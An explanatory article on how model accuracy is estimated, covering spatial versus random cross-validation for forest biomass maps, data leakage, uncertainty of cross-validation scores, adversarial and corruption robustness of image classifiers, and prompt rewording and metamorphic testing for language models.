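Ecologists map forest biomass by measuring trees in some places and fitting a model that predicts biomass elsewhere from satellite and climate data. They can't wait for a later outcome to check the map, as a bank can with a forecast, so they usually estimate its error by cross-validation on the plots they already have. The estimate depends heavily on how they divide those plots into folds.

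### A model of central African forests

Aboveground biomass is the dry mass of the living trees on a piece of land, excluding their roots. Researchers use it to estimate how much carbon a forest holds. By 2020 they had two reference maps of aboveground biomass across the tropics. Both came from models with good validation scores, yet they showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) attributed the contradiction to the validation and built a model of the same kind to test this explanation.

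Their data came from the inventories of 113 logging concessions in five countries, which cover 11.8 million trees in 191,563 plots. They averaged the plots within each square kilometre and discarded squares with too few plots, thin canopy or recent clearing, which left 28,225 squares. For each square they had 27 variables on climate, terrain and soil, and nine on the light that the forest reflects, measured by NASA's MODIS satellite instruments. They then fitted a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each decision tree sorts the squares by a series of thresholds, such as 1,700 millimetres of yearly rainfall.

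Under random ten-fold cross-validation, the model's root mean square error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19 percent of the mean biomass. Its R², here the squared correlation between predicted and observed biomass, was 0.53. Ploton and colleagues then grouped the squares into 44 geographical clusters, none more than 150 kilometres across, and held out one whole cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Predicting the training average everywhere, without climate or satellite data, gave an error of 82 tonnes. The 36 variables therefore reduced the error by 31 percent in the random cross-validation and by 5 percent in the spatial one.

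### How a random split tests a model on near-copies

Neighbouring squares of forest tend to have similar biomass. This spatial autocorrelation extends to about 120 kilometres in these data. When a random ten-fold split holds out a square, each of its neighbours has a nine in ten chance of staying in the training data. If the square has four sampled neighbours, the chance that all four are held out with it is about 1 in 10,000. Nearly every test square therefore has a very similar neighbour in the training data.

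A near-copy is enough for a good score. Suppose a model uses nothing except the biomass $z$ of one neighbouring square, whose correlation with the test square is $\rho$. If the mean biomass is $\mu$ and varies equally at both places, the best linear prediction is

$$\hat y = \mu + \rho\,(z - \mu),$$

and its R² is $\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.73 between neighbours gives an R² of 0.53, the score from the random split, without any information on climate or reflected light. At a distance where the correlation has dropped to zero, R² is zero as well.

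The random forest did not receive the biomass of neighbouring squares or any square's coordinates. But a square's 36 values are distinctive enough to reveal roughly where it is. When Ploton and colleagues trained another model to predict a square's coordinates from the same variables, its typical error was only about 25 kilometres. For example, a district might have dense forest and an unusual mix of rainfall and slope that has nothing to do with the density. The model learns to associate that mix with high biomass, and the association holds for every held-out square from the district. If an unsampled district has the same mix but thinner forest, the map will be wrong there, and no random split of the sampled squares can reveal the error.

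Further tests support this explanation. A model that received only the coordinates did about as well as the one with 36 variables. Ploton and colleagues also held out single squares and removed every training square within a chosen radius of them. With no buffer, R² was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 kilometres away, and to practically zero beyond 100. They left out test squares whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so extrapolation in one variable does not explain the drop. Checking the model's errors for a spatial pattern, a common diagnostic, would not have revealed the problem, because the errors under the random split no longer had one.

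The finding applies to the variables that Ploton and colleagues tested, and they concede that seasonal changes in reflected light might be more informative about biomass. But they suspect that other maps have the same fault. A global map of nematodes, tiny soil worms, had an R² of 0.86 under random cross-validation, and Ploton and colleagues got 0.80 using only the coordinates.

### Average accuracy over a known area

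Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) rejected this remedy in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They define a map's accuracy as an average over all its squares, including those next to a plot. Spatial cross-validation leaves the plots near each test plot out of the training data, so it measures error only for squares far from any data, where prediction is usually hardest.

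They recommend a probability sample instead. The mapmaker draws new test locations at random from the whole map, so that every square has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Some will lie close to training plots, but only in proportion to how common such squares are on the map. The resulting estimate is unbiased no matter how strongly neighbouring squares resemble each other.

Wadoux and colleagues compared the methods on an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 kilometre area of the Amazon, which they treated as the truth so they could calculate a model's exact error. They drew 500 training squares, fitted a random forest, estimated its error in several ways and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training squares were spread evenly or at random, and too optimistic when they were clustered. Spatial cross-validation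 was too pessimistic in all three patterns, most of all with a buffer of 350 kilometres around each test square.

The clustered pattern is the one that resembles central Africa, where the logging inventories form dense patches with wide gaps between them. By Wadoux and colleagues' own results, then, the R² of 0.53 is probably too high for a map of the whole region, while 0.14 may be too low. Suppose half of the map's squares lie close to a plot and have an error of 56.5 tonnes, and the other half lie far away and have an error of 82. The error for the whole map is

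$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(56.5^2 + 82^2\right)} \approx 70.4 \text{ tonnes per hectare},$$

which neither kind of cross-validation would return.

Random cross-validation estimates the error at new places that are as close to the plots as the plots are to each other. If the plots are spread evenly over the map, this is also the map's average error. Spatial cross-validation estimates the error in places with no plots nearby, which matters to someone who wants to use the model in a neighbouring country. A probability sample estimates the average error for the whole area wherever the training plots are, but field teams may have to walk for days to reach a random point in roadless forest, and Wadoux and colleagues accept that such sampling is not always feasible.

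They also complain that Ploton and colleagues never examined how strongly biomass is related to the predictors, and so had no clear idea of what it would mean to validate a model rather than a map. That seems too harsh, because the comparison with the coordinates-only model does concern the predictors, and suggests that they contributed little beyond location.

### Matching the split to the map

Most maps cover areas that are neither evenly sampled nor entirely unsampled. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) therefore proposes choosing the folds to suit the map. The mapmaker calculates the distance from every square on the map to the nearest plot, then looks for folds in which the held-out plots are about as far from the nearest remaining plot as the squares are from the nearest plot.

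Linnenbrink and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure how well two sets of distances agree. For two lists of equal length, it is the average gap between corresponding entries after both lists are sorted. If three plots have their nearest neighbours at 1, 2 and 3 kilometres, and three squares on the map have their nearest plots at 10, 20 and 60 kilometres, the gaps are 9, 18 and 57 kilometres and the average is 28. With random folds, the distances from held-out plots to the nearest training plots would be roughly those in the first list, so the map would look more accurate than it is. Another approach is to keep the folds unchanged and give more weight to errors from plots whose situation resembles that of the squares on the map.

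Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon simulation with two more sampling patterns, one that left some areas unsampled and one that put all the plots outside the mapped region. Matched folds gave reliable estimates in every pattern except the last, where every form of cross-validation overestimated the map's accuracy. Even when the folds match the distances to a new region, the region may have conditions that none of the plots have.

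For such cases they recommend publishing the map and its score only for an "area of applicability", in effect the map's operating range. This is the set of squares whose predictor values differ from the training data by no more than those of the held-out plots did. Compared with random folds, more widely separated folds produce a worse score that applies to a larger area.

Some mapmakers now report scores from both ordinary and spatial cross-validation. *Mapping the density of giant trees in the Amazon*, published in 2025, reports an error of 4.8 trees per square kilometre under ordinary k-fold cross-validation and 10.5 under spatial cross-validation. Which figure applies to a district depends on how close it is to the surveyed strips.

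### Which model the estimate describes

Even with suitable folds, the k-fold average error does not come from the final model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, examined how closely it follows the final model's error. They distinguish the error of the model fitted to the data at hand from the average error of models fitted to many other samples of the same size from the same source. A developer about to release a model wants to know the error of that particular model. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise of constant size, they proved that cross-validation estimates the average error across samples better than it estimates the error of the particular model.

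The proof uses the standard result that, under these assumptions, the coefficients and residuals from a least-squares fit are statistically independent once the inputs are fixed. The final model's error on new cases depends on the coefficients and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, so the estimate gives no information about whether this particular fit is more or less accurate than usual. Suppose two laboratories measure the same 100 sites with independent measurement errors, and each fits a regression. The second laboratory's cross-validation result is exactly as good an estimate of the error of the first laboratory's model as the first laboratory's own result.

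The proof covers only this kind of regression. In simulations with logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, Bates and colleagues found a small correlation between the estimate and the final model's error. When the cases greatly outnumber the variables, the two errors are so similar that the distinction hardly matters.

### The uncertainty of the estimate

Developers often calculate a confidence interval for a cross-validation result as if the held-out errors were independent. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 90 cases and 1,000 variables, such intervals missed the true error 31 percent of the time instead of the intended 10 percent. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate.

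The held-out errors are correlated because every case serves in training as well as in testing. For 90 cases in ten folds, the variance of the average error $\bar e$ is

$$\operatorname{var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{90}\,a_1 + \frac{8}{90}\,a_2 + \frac{81}{90}\,a_3,$$

where $a_1$ is the variance of a single error, $a_2$ the covariance of two errors in the same fold and $a_3$ the covariance of two errors in different folds. The usual interval assumes that $a_2$ and $a_3$ are zero. In the simulation, it understated the variance by a factor of about 2.65. An average correlation of only 0.018 between errors is enough to do that, because 89 of the 90 parts of the formula are covariances.

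Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance based on a single run is unbiased for every distribution of the data, so the developer cannot count on correcting the interval with covariances estimated from the same run. If $\mu$ is the true mean error, squared errors average $a_1 + \mu^2$, products of two errors within a fold average $a_2 + \mu^2$, and products of errors from different folds average $a_3 + \mu^2$. Weighting these by 1/90, 8/90 and 81/90, as in the formula, gives the variance plus $\mu^2$, but $\mu$ is unknown. Subtracting the square of the observed average $\bar e$ instead doesn't help, because the weighted sum of the observed products is exactly $\bar e^2$ and the result is always zero. If all the errors in one run are high, the developer cannot tell whether the model is bad or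 the errors happened to rise together.

Bates and colleagues avoid this problem by running cross-validation repeatedly. Each time, they set one fold aside, cross-validate on the rest, and compare the resulting estimate with the error on the held-out fold. The average squared gap, minus the part due to noise in the held-out fold, measures how far off cross-validation tends to be. In a logistic regression with 100 cases and 20 variables, the usual confidence intervals missed the true error 18 percent of the time and theirs missed it 8 percent, against a target of 10 percent. The method requires thousands of model fits.

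All of this assumes that the cases are independent. Squares of forest within 100 kilometres of one another are not, so an interval that treats 28,225 of them as independent would be far too narrow, even if the model was not trained on the test squares.

### Nested, grouped and time-ordered folds

Nested cross-validation prevents a developer from choosing a model and scoring it on the same held-out data. Suppose she tries 20 settings of a model on 100 yes-or-no cases, and all 20 are no better than a coin toss. Each setting's score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the best score, which she reports, will be about 59 percent on average. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) states that this bias grows with the number of options a developer tries and shrinks only slowly with more data.

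To avoid choosing a setting and scoring it on the same data, the developer can use nested cross-validation, which runs a second cross-validation inside the training part of each fold. The developer picks the setting with the inner cross-validation, then scores the result once on the outer fold. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, the search takes 500 model fits. The score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of setting, which may differ from fold to fold. Bates and colleagues use the same name for their method for intervals, which has a different purpose. Linnenbrink and colleagues note that most mapping studies still use one cross-validation to choose the model, and often for the final score as well.

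Grouped cross-validation keeps related cases in the same fold. If a data set holds ten X-rays from each of 100 patients, a random split trains the model on about nine of a patient's images and tests it on the tenth. The model can then score well by recognising the patient's bones. Holding out whole patients prevents this, and Ploton and colleagues apply the same idea to places with their 44 clusters. The right grouping depends on how the software will be used. If a clinic wants to use it to follow the same 100 patients for years, their earlier images will be available to it, so holding out whole patients makes the test too hard.

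Time-ordered cross-validation repeats a back-test at several dates, each time training the model only on information available before the test period. A lender might train on loans from 2003 and test on 2004, then train on 2003 and 2004 and test on 2005, and so on. This restriction applies to loan outcomes as well as loan dates. If a borrower took out a loan in 2004 and defaulted in 2006, the lender did not know about the default at the start of 2005, so the model tested on 2005 must not use it.

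### Leakage that no split can remove

Randomly splitting clustered plots causes leakage if the map covers places without plots nearby, because the test plots have training plots close to them and those places do not. Better folds prevent this kind of leakage. Other kinds arise before the developer splits the data, or come from the variables themselves.

Held-out data often leak into training through the choice of variables. Suppose a researcher has 20 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 yes-or-no genetic markers that are pure noise. By chance, about 13 of the markers will agree with the diagnosis in at least 17 of the 20 patients. She keeps only those 13, then cross-validates a model that takes a majority vote among them. The model gets almost every held-out patient right, because she used those patients' diagnoses to pick the markers. On new patients it is right half the time. If she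 had chosen the markers afresh within each training part, cross-validation would have shown accuracy no better than chance on average.

Barnard's software enforces this order for every step that learns from the data, including filling in missing values and rescaling variables. Nested folds alone do not help a researcher who has already done those steps on the full data set. Barnard also cites a review of 62 studies that applied machine learning to Covid-19 scans. The reviewers found that none were of potential clinical use because of flaws in their methods, and they listed leakage as one of the most common faults in models trained on small medical data sets.

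An input variable can also reveal the outcome that the model is meant to predict. A loan model that receives the amount recovered by debt collectors will identify defaulters almost perfectly, but that amount doesn't exist when the bank decides on the loan. Cross-validation of any kind will miss this fault because the variable is present in every fold. Somebody has to read the list of inputs and check when each value became known.

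An implausibly good score is a reason to check the list of input variables. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) reports an AUROC of 1.0000 on held-out loans for models trained on loans from the platform Lending Club. AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so this score means practically perfect separation. The paper attributes the score to the "high separability" of the variables but does not list them, so readers cannot tell whether leakage was the cause.

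Another figure in the same preprint cannot be right as described. Baviskar reports that in the calmer of two market periods, flagging the riskiest tenth of the 2,000 test loans missed only 2.9 percent of the defaults. But 17.4 percent of the loans defaulted, or 348, and only 200 were flagged, so even a perfect model would have missed 148 defaults, or 42.5 percent.

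## Small changes to the inputs of image classifiers

Cross-validation measures a model's error on inputs as recorded. It doesn't measure the error when a camera shakes or when someone alters an image to mislead the model. Image classifiers, which assign each picture to a class such as "cat" or "truck", can make far more errors on such images. An ordinary neural network on the public leaderboard RobustBench correctly labels 94.78 percent of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. If attackers may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice, they can make the network mislabel every test picture.

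Researchers can quantify an image classifier's robustness to small input changes in three ways. They can measure its average error under everyday corruptions such as blur, measure its accuracy under the worst change up to a given size, or prove that no change up to a given size can alter its answer.

### Average error under common corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the test set ImageNet-C. They made it by applying 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as pixelation. Each type has five levels of severity, so the test set contains 75 corrupted versions of each image. Developers should not train on these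 corruptions. Earlier researchers had found that training on one kind of blur doesn't prepare a network for other kinds, so a good score after such training would be weak evidence of how well the classifier handles corruptions outside the test.

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides an object, while extra brightness seldom does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's error rates by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error and its mean over all 15 types are

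$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad mCE = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} CE_c.$$

Suppose AlexNet mislabels 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of images at the five levels of fog, and a newer network mislabels 30, 40, 52, 66 and 82 percent. The sums are 350 and 270, so the newer network's corruption error for fog is 77 percent.

The newer network may do better in fog simply because it recognises objects better in any weather, not because it is more robust. Suppose it mislabels 20 percent of clean images and AlexNet mislabels 40 percent. Summed over the five levels of fog, the error rate then rises by 170 percentage points for the newer network and 150 for AlexNet. The relative corruption error is the ratio of these increases, 113 percent, so by this measure the newer network is less robust to fog than AlexNet.

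Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same pattern in real networks. ResNet-50, a popular network at the time, mislabelled 23.9 percent of clean images, compared with 43.5 percent for AlexNet, and its mean corruption error (mCE) was 76.7 percent. By the relative measure, however, networks had made almost no progress since AlexNet. ResNet-50's corruption error also varied widely between corruptions: it was 57 percent for brightness but 89 percent for frosted-glass blur.

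*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the mCE and the plain average of the 75 error rates, and notes that researchers have used slightly different versions of the test. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### Worst-case accuracy and why attacks give only an upper bound

An average over blur and fog is of little use against someone who picks the change after studying the classifier. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier gives the right label for every permitted version of it:

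$$A(e) = \Pr\big[f(x') = y \ \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le e\big].$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label and $e$ the largest permitted change. Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Testers cannot try every permitted version of a picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and if each may change by up to 8 steps in either direction, the number of permitted versions has more than 3,700 digits. Testers instead use an attack, which is a program that searches for a version the classifier gets wrong. A common attack, projected gradient descent, calculates how each colour value affects the classifier's error, changes every value slightly in the direction that increases the error, moves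 any value that has left the permitted range back into it, and repeats.

An attack can show that a classifier fails on an image, but it can't show that the classifier is robust there, because it may miss a change that would cause an error. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 unaltered images, and an attack makes it mislabel 300 of those 900. Its worst-case accuracy is then at most 60 percent. If a second attack succeeds on 100 of the remaining 600, the bound drops to 50 percent. Further attacks may lower the bound but can't raise it.

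Some defences make the gradient useless to an attack without removing the classifier's errors, so the RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and counts a picture as correctly classified only if none of them causes an error. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original publications did for almost every defence. In late 2020, the leaderboard included four published defences with worst-case accuracies between 0 and 1.35 percent. AutoAttack can miss errors too, so the leaderboard's maintainers also invite attacks designed for a particular defence.

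The choice of attack can also matter when measuring good defences. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for four robust ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images. A robust version of ResNet-101 has a worst-case accuracy of 46.5 percent under 100 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.2 percent under AutoAttack.

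### Certificates from randomised smoothing

A certificate proves that no permitted change can alter the classifier's answer, which gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Exact proofs are infeasible for large networks, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a different classifier built from the network. This smoothed classifier adds random noise to every colour value in an image, uses the network to label the result, repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most frequent label.

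The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network gives the most frequent label to a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change for any change to the image with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$,

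$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64.$$

Colour values run from 0 to 1 here, so an attacker who stays within this radius could change one value by about 163 of its 255 steps, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues work out which network, among all those that give label A with probability $p_A$ around the original image, would lose the most from a shift of length $L$. Even for that network, the probability of label A remains at least

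$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{L}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, label A's frequency is still at least 75 percent after a shift of 0.3. The bound falls to 50 percent at a shift of 0.64, and beyond that label A may no longer be the most frequent. The argument requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size.

In practice $p_A$ isn't known exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and use a cautious lower limit, which leaves at most a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate. If 90,000 of the copies get label A, the certified radius is about 0.63 instead of 0.64. Even if all 100,000 do, the radius can't exceed about 3.8 times $\sigma$. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds.

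More noise allows larger certified radii but also hides more of the picture. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a smoothed classifier labelled 67 percent of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, including 49 percent with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, 44 percent were labelled correctly, including 12 percent with a certified radius of at least 3.

These percentages are not comparable with the AutoAttack scores above, which use the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224-pixel picture by 4 steps produces an $\ell_2$ norm of about 6, twelve times the radius of 0.5. But changing a single value by 100 steps stays within that radius and far exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

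### Leading scores in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table combines Bunzel's CIFAR-10 figures with Reznik and colleagues' scores for Swin-L, the strongest of their four ImageNet classifiers.

| Test set | Best ordinary classifier, clean | Leading robust classifier, clean | The same classifier under AutoAttack | Permitted change per colour value |
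|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 8 of 255 |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 79.7% | 62.3% | 4 of 255 |

In the standings from late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 score under the same attack was 65.88 percent, so the record has risen by about nine points. Bunzel's list ends with models published in 2024, so a newer model may have passed these scores. The table also leaves out blur, noise and fog. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 percent dates from 2019 and doesn't show how today's classifiers perform on ImageNet-C.

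### The dispute over a trade-off

The robust classifiers in the table are several percentage points less accurate on clean pictures than the best ordinary ones. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller changes could mislead the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the change needed to mislead a model shrank by about two thirds as accuracy rose from 60 to 80 percent.

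Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable, however many training examples there are. In the data they invented, every input belongs to class +1 or class −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the class in 95 percent of cases and its opposite in the rest. It also has many weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1.

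Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9 percent of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can swap the two means, and the sign of the average is then right 0.1 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack.

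On such data, no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust to the attack. Suppose that the strong feature matches the class in 950 of 1,000 inputs and is misleading in the other 50. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy makes ten errors. Even if all ten are among the 50 misleading inputs, it classifies the other 40, or 80 percent, against the strong feature. The attack makes each of the 950 look exactly like a misleading input of the other class, so the classifier gets 80 percent of these wrong and only 190 right. The attack also makes the 50 misleading inputs look like normal inputs of the wrong class, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. Its worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 19 percent. For a classifier with 96 percent accuracy, the limit is 76 percent.

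In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that real pictures of different classes are separated by a gap, unlike Tsipras and colleagues' data, in which the normal distributions of the two classes overlap. They measured how close pictures of different classes come to each other in four standard collections. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, on a scale of 0 to 1. The usual attack changes values by 0.031. Suppose a classifier assigns every picture to the class with the nearest genuine picture. If the classes are always at least 0.212 apart, a change smaller than 0.106, half that distance, leaves a picture closest to its own class, so the classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to that size.

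Yang and colleagues blame the training methods for the loss. The most common method is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training pictures and trains the network to label them correctly anyway. On CIFAR-10 this lowered clean accuracy from 93.8 to 83.5 percent. Under attack, the network correctly classified about 93 percent of its training pictures but only 43.5 percent of new ones, so much of its robustness didn't carry over. Dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the worst-case accuracy of a related method from 48.6 to 52.3 percent without lowering its clean accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one robust network was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart both on clean digits (99.59 versus 99.51 percent) and under attack (98.73 versus 86.01 percent).

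The proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can train it. The hypothetical classifier would require every possible picture of every class for comparison, and a developer has only a sample of them.

Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary network of the same architecture and found that the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures. Across all four of his benchmarks, only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by 0.4 points. The ImageNet comparison may understate the loss, because he used ordinary networks trained with their original recipes rather than later, improved ones. The gap has narrowed, but on ImageNet the robust models from 2024 still averaged more than 13 points below the best ordinary classifier.

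These results are consistent with Yang and colleagues' expectation that existing methods reduce accuracy. They don't show that the loss is unavoidable, as it is in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data. A developer who needs protection against attacks should still plan for a loss of several percentage points and measure it. Bunzel complains that most papers on robust models don't report the accuracy of an ordinary model for comparison, so a reader who sees an accuracy of 84 percent on unaltered images can't tell whether making the model robust lowered it by two points or ten.

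### When a classifier is too insensitive

Worst-case accuracy and certificates both rest on the assumption that a small change to an image does not change its correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that break this assumption. They turned a 3 into a 5 by altering only 20 pixels of an MNIST digit. The usual robustness test would count a classifier as correct for still labeling the altered image "3", even though the correct label is now "5".

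Researchers wrote a program that took a test digit, found the most similar training digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and made the test digit look more like it by changing each pixel by at most 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labelled samples of the results. At least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label for 37 percent of the program's 100 digits and 88 percent of the handmade ones.

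Tramèr and colleagues ran these digits through a network certified to give the correct label on at least 87 percent of the MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4. The network gave the original label on 96 percent of the program's 100 digits, but its label matched the one people gave on only 63 percent. On the handmade digits, the labels matched on 12 percent. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when people no longer consider that label right.

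Robust training made this fault worse. With a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label to 33 percent of the digits that people had relabelled, while a network trained to resist changes of that size gave it to none. Ordinary test sets don't reveal the problem because they contain few such ambiguous digits. MNIST's creators centred and cleaned the digits, and even the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, which would hardly be true of everyday handwriting.

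The experiment also weakens the argument from separated classes. Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training digits from different classes always differ by at least 0.737 in some pixel. Yet people gave new labels to digits that Tramèr and colleagues had changed by only 0.3. So the gap between training digits from different classes is much wider than the gap between all the images people read as a 3 and all those they read as a 5. Yang and colleagues' usual MNIST limit of 0.1 may still be safe, but the gap they measured between training digits can't establish that it is.

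Choosing a smaller limit only partly helps. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch, one with the bird replaced by a pineapple and one with faint random noise added. Both changes have the same $\ell_2$ norm. A classifier that ignores every change of that size will still label the pineapple a goldfinch, while one trained only for smaller changes may misclassify the noisy picture. A better measure of distance would rank every change that preserves the label below every change that alters it. But with such a measure, one could label any new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example, so finding the measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

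Insensitivity alone is a poor definition of robustness, because a program that answers "cat" to every picture meets it. The next table applies three possible criteria to a picture of the digit 3 before and after a small change.

| What people see, before and after | The classifier's answers | Same answer? | Original label kept? | Correct for the changed picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 3 | 3, then 8 | No | No | No |
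| 3, then 3 | 8, then 8 | Yes | No | No |
| 3, then 5 | 3, then 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3, then 5 | 3, then 5 | No | No | Yes |

Hendrycks and Dietterich's second test set, ImageNet-P, uses the criterion "same answer". It slightly alters a picture in a series of steps, such as shifts of one pixel, and counts how often the classifier's answer changes. This needs no labels, but it can't detect a stable mistake such as the one in the second row. Worst-case accuracy uses the criterion "original label kept". It detects the stable mistake, but it also fails the classifier in the last row, the only one that classifies both pictures correctly. The ISO/IEC definition of robustness, a system's ability to maintain its level of performance, fits only the criterion in the last column.

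That criterion takes a lot of work to apply because people have to relabel the changed pictures. For very small changes, testers can usually rely on the original label instead. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changing the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images by 25 steps out of 255, about three times the RobustBench limit, reliably misled people. Testers who allow larger changes have to check the labels, and should include some changes that ought to alter the classifier's answer.

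Reznik and colleagues tested whether current robust classifiers place the boundaries between classes where people do. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of their four robust classifiers would confidently choose different classes, and asked 60 people which of the two classes fitted better. Each classifier agreed with individual people on 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, while the majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer 85 to 87 percent of the time. The classifiers' average must be 50 percent, because on every such picture one of the two agrees with the person and the other disagrees. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in producing the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while people agreed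 with one another 81.3 percent of the time.

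## Reworded prompts and repeated runs in language models

For a language model, a small change to the prompt (the text that the model receives) has to mean one that preserves the prompt's meaning. Text has no scale like the steps of brightness that a tester can use to measure small changes to an image. "Refund the customer" and "Don't refund the customer" differ by one word but ask for opposite actions. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", an example from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), ask for the same thing but share only the word "my".

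Someone has to judge whether a reworded prompt keeps its original meaning, and that judgment can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o reword a customer's request for a flight with three checked bags. One version mentions "a few bags with me" and gives the total as three, without saying that the bags should be checked. An agent that books cabin bags has followed the new wording, but the test would count this as a failure.

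The output is also harder to score. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "the French capital" may all be correct answers to one question, and a request for a summary has no single expected output. The same prompt can also produce different outputs, because a language model usually draws each piece of its text at random from a list of likely continuations. If a model answers a question correctly in 80 percent of runs regardless of the wording, a tester who runs the original and the reworded prompt once each will get one right and one wrong answer 32 percent of the time. She has to run both prompts several times before attributing a difference to the wording.

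### Metamorphic testing

In metamorphic testing, the tester checks a relation between two outputs and doesn't need to know the correct answer to either prompt. Suppose she asks a model how long it takes to drive from Oslo to Bergen with two half-hour stops, then asks the same question with three half-hour stops. The second correct answer must be 30 minutes longer than the first. If the model returns 8 hours and 8 hours 10 minutes, at least one answer is wrong.

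As with local robustness, a model can pass and still be wrong. If it returns 5 hours and 5 hours 30 minutes, it passes, although the drive alone takes about seven hours.

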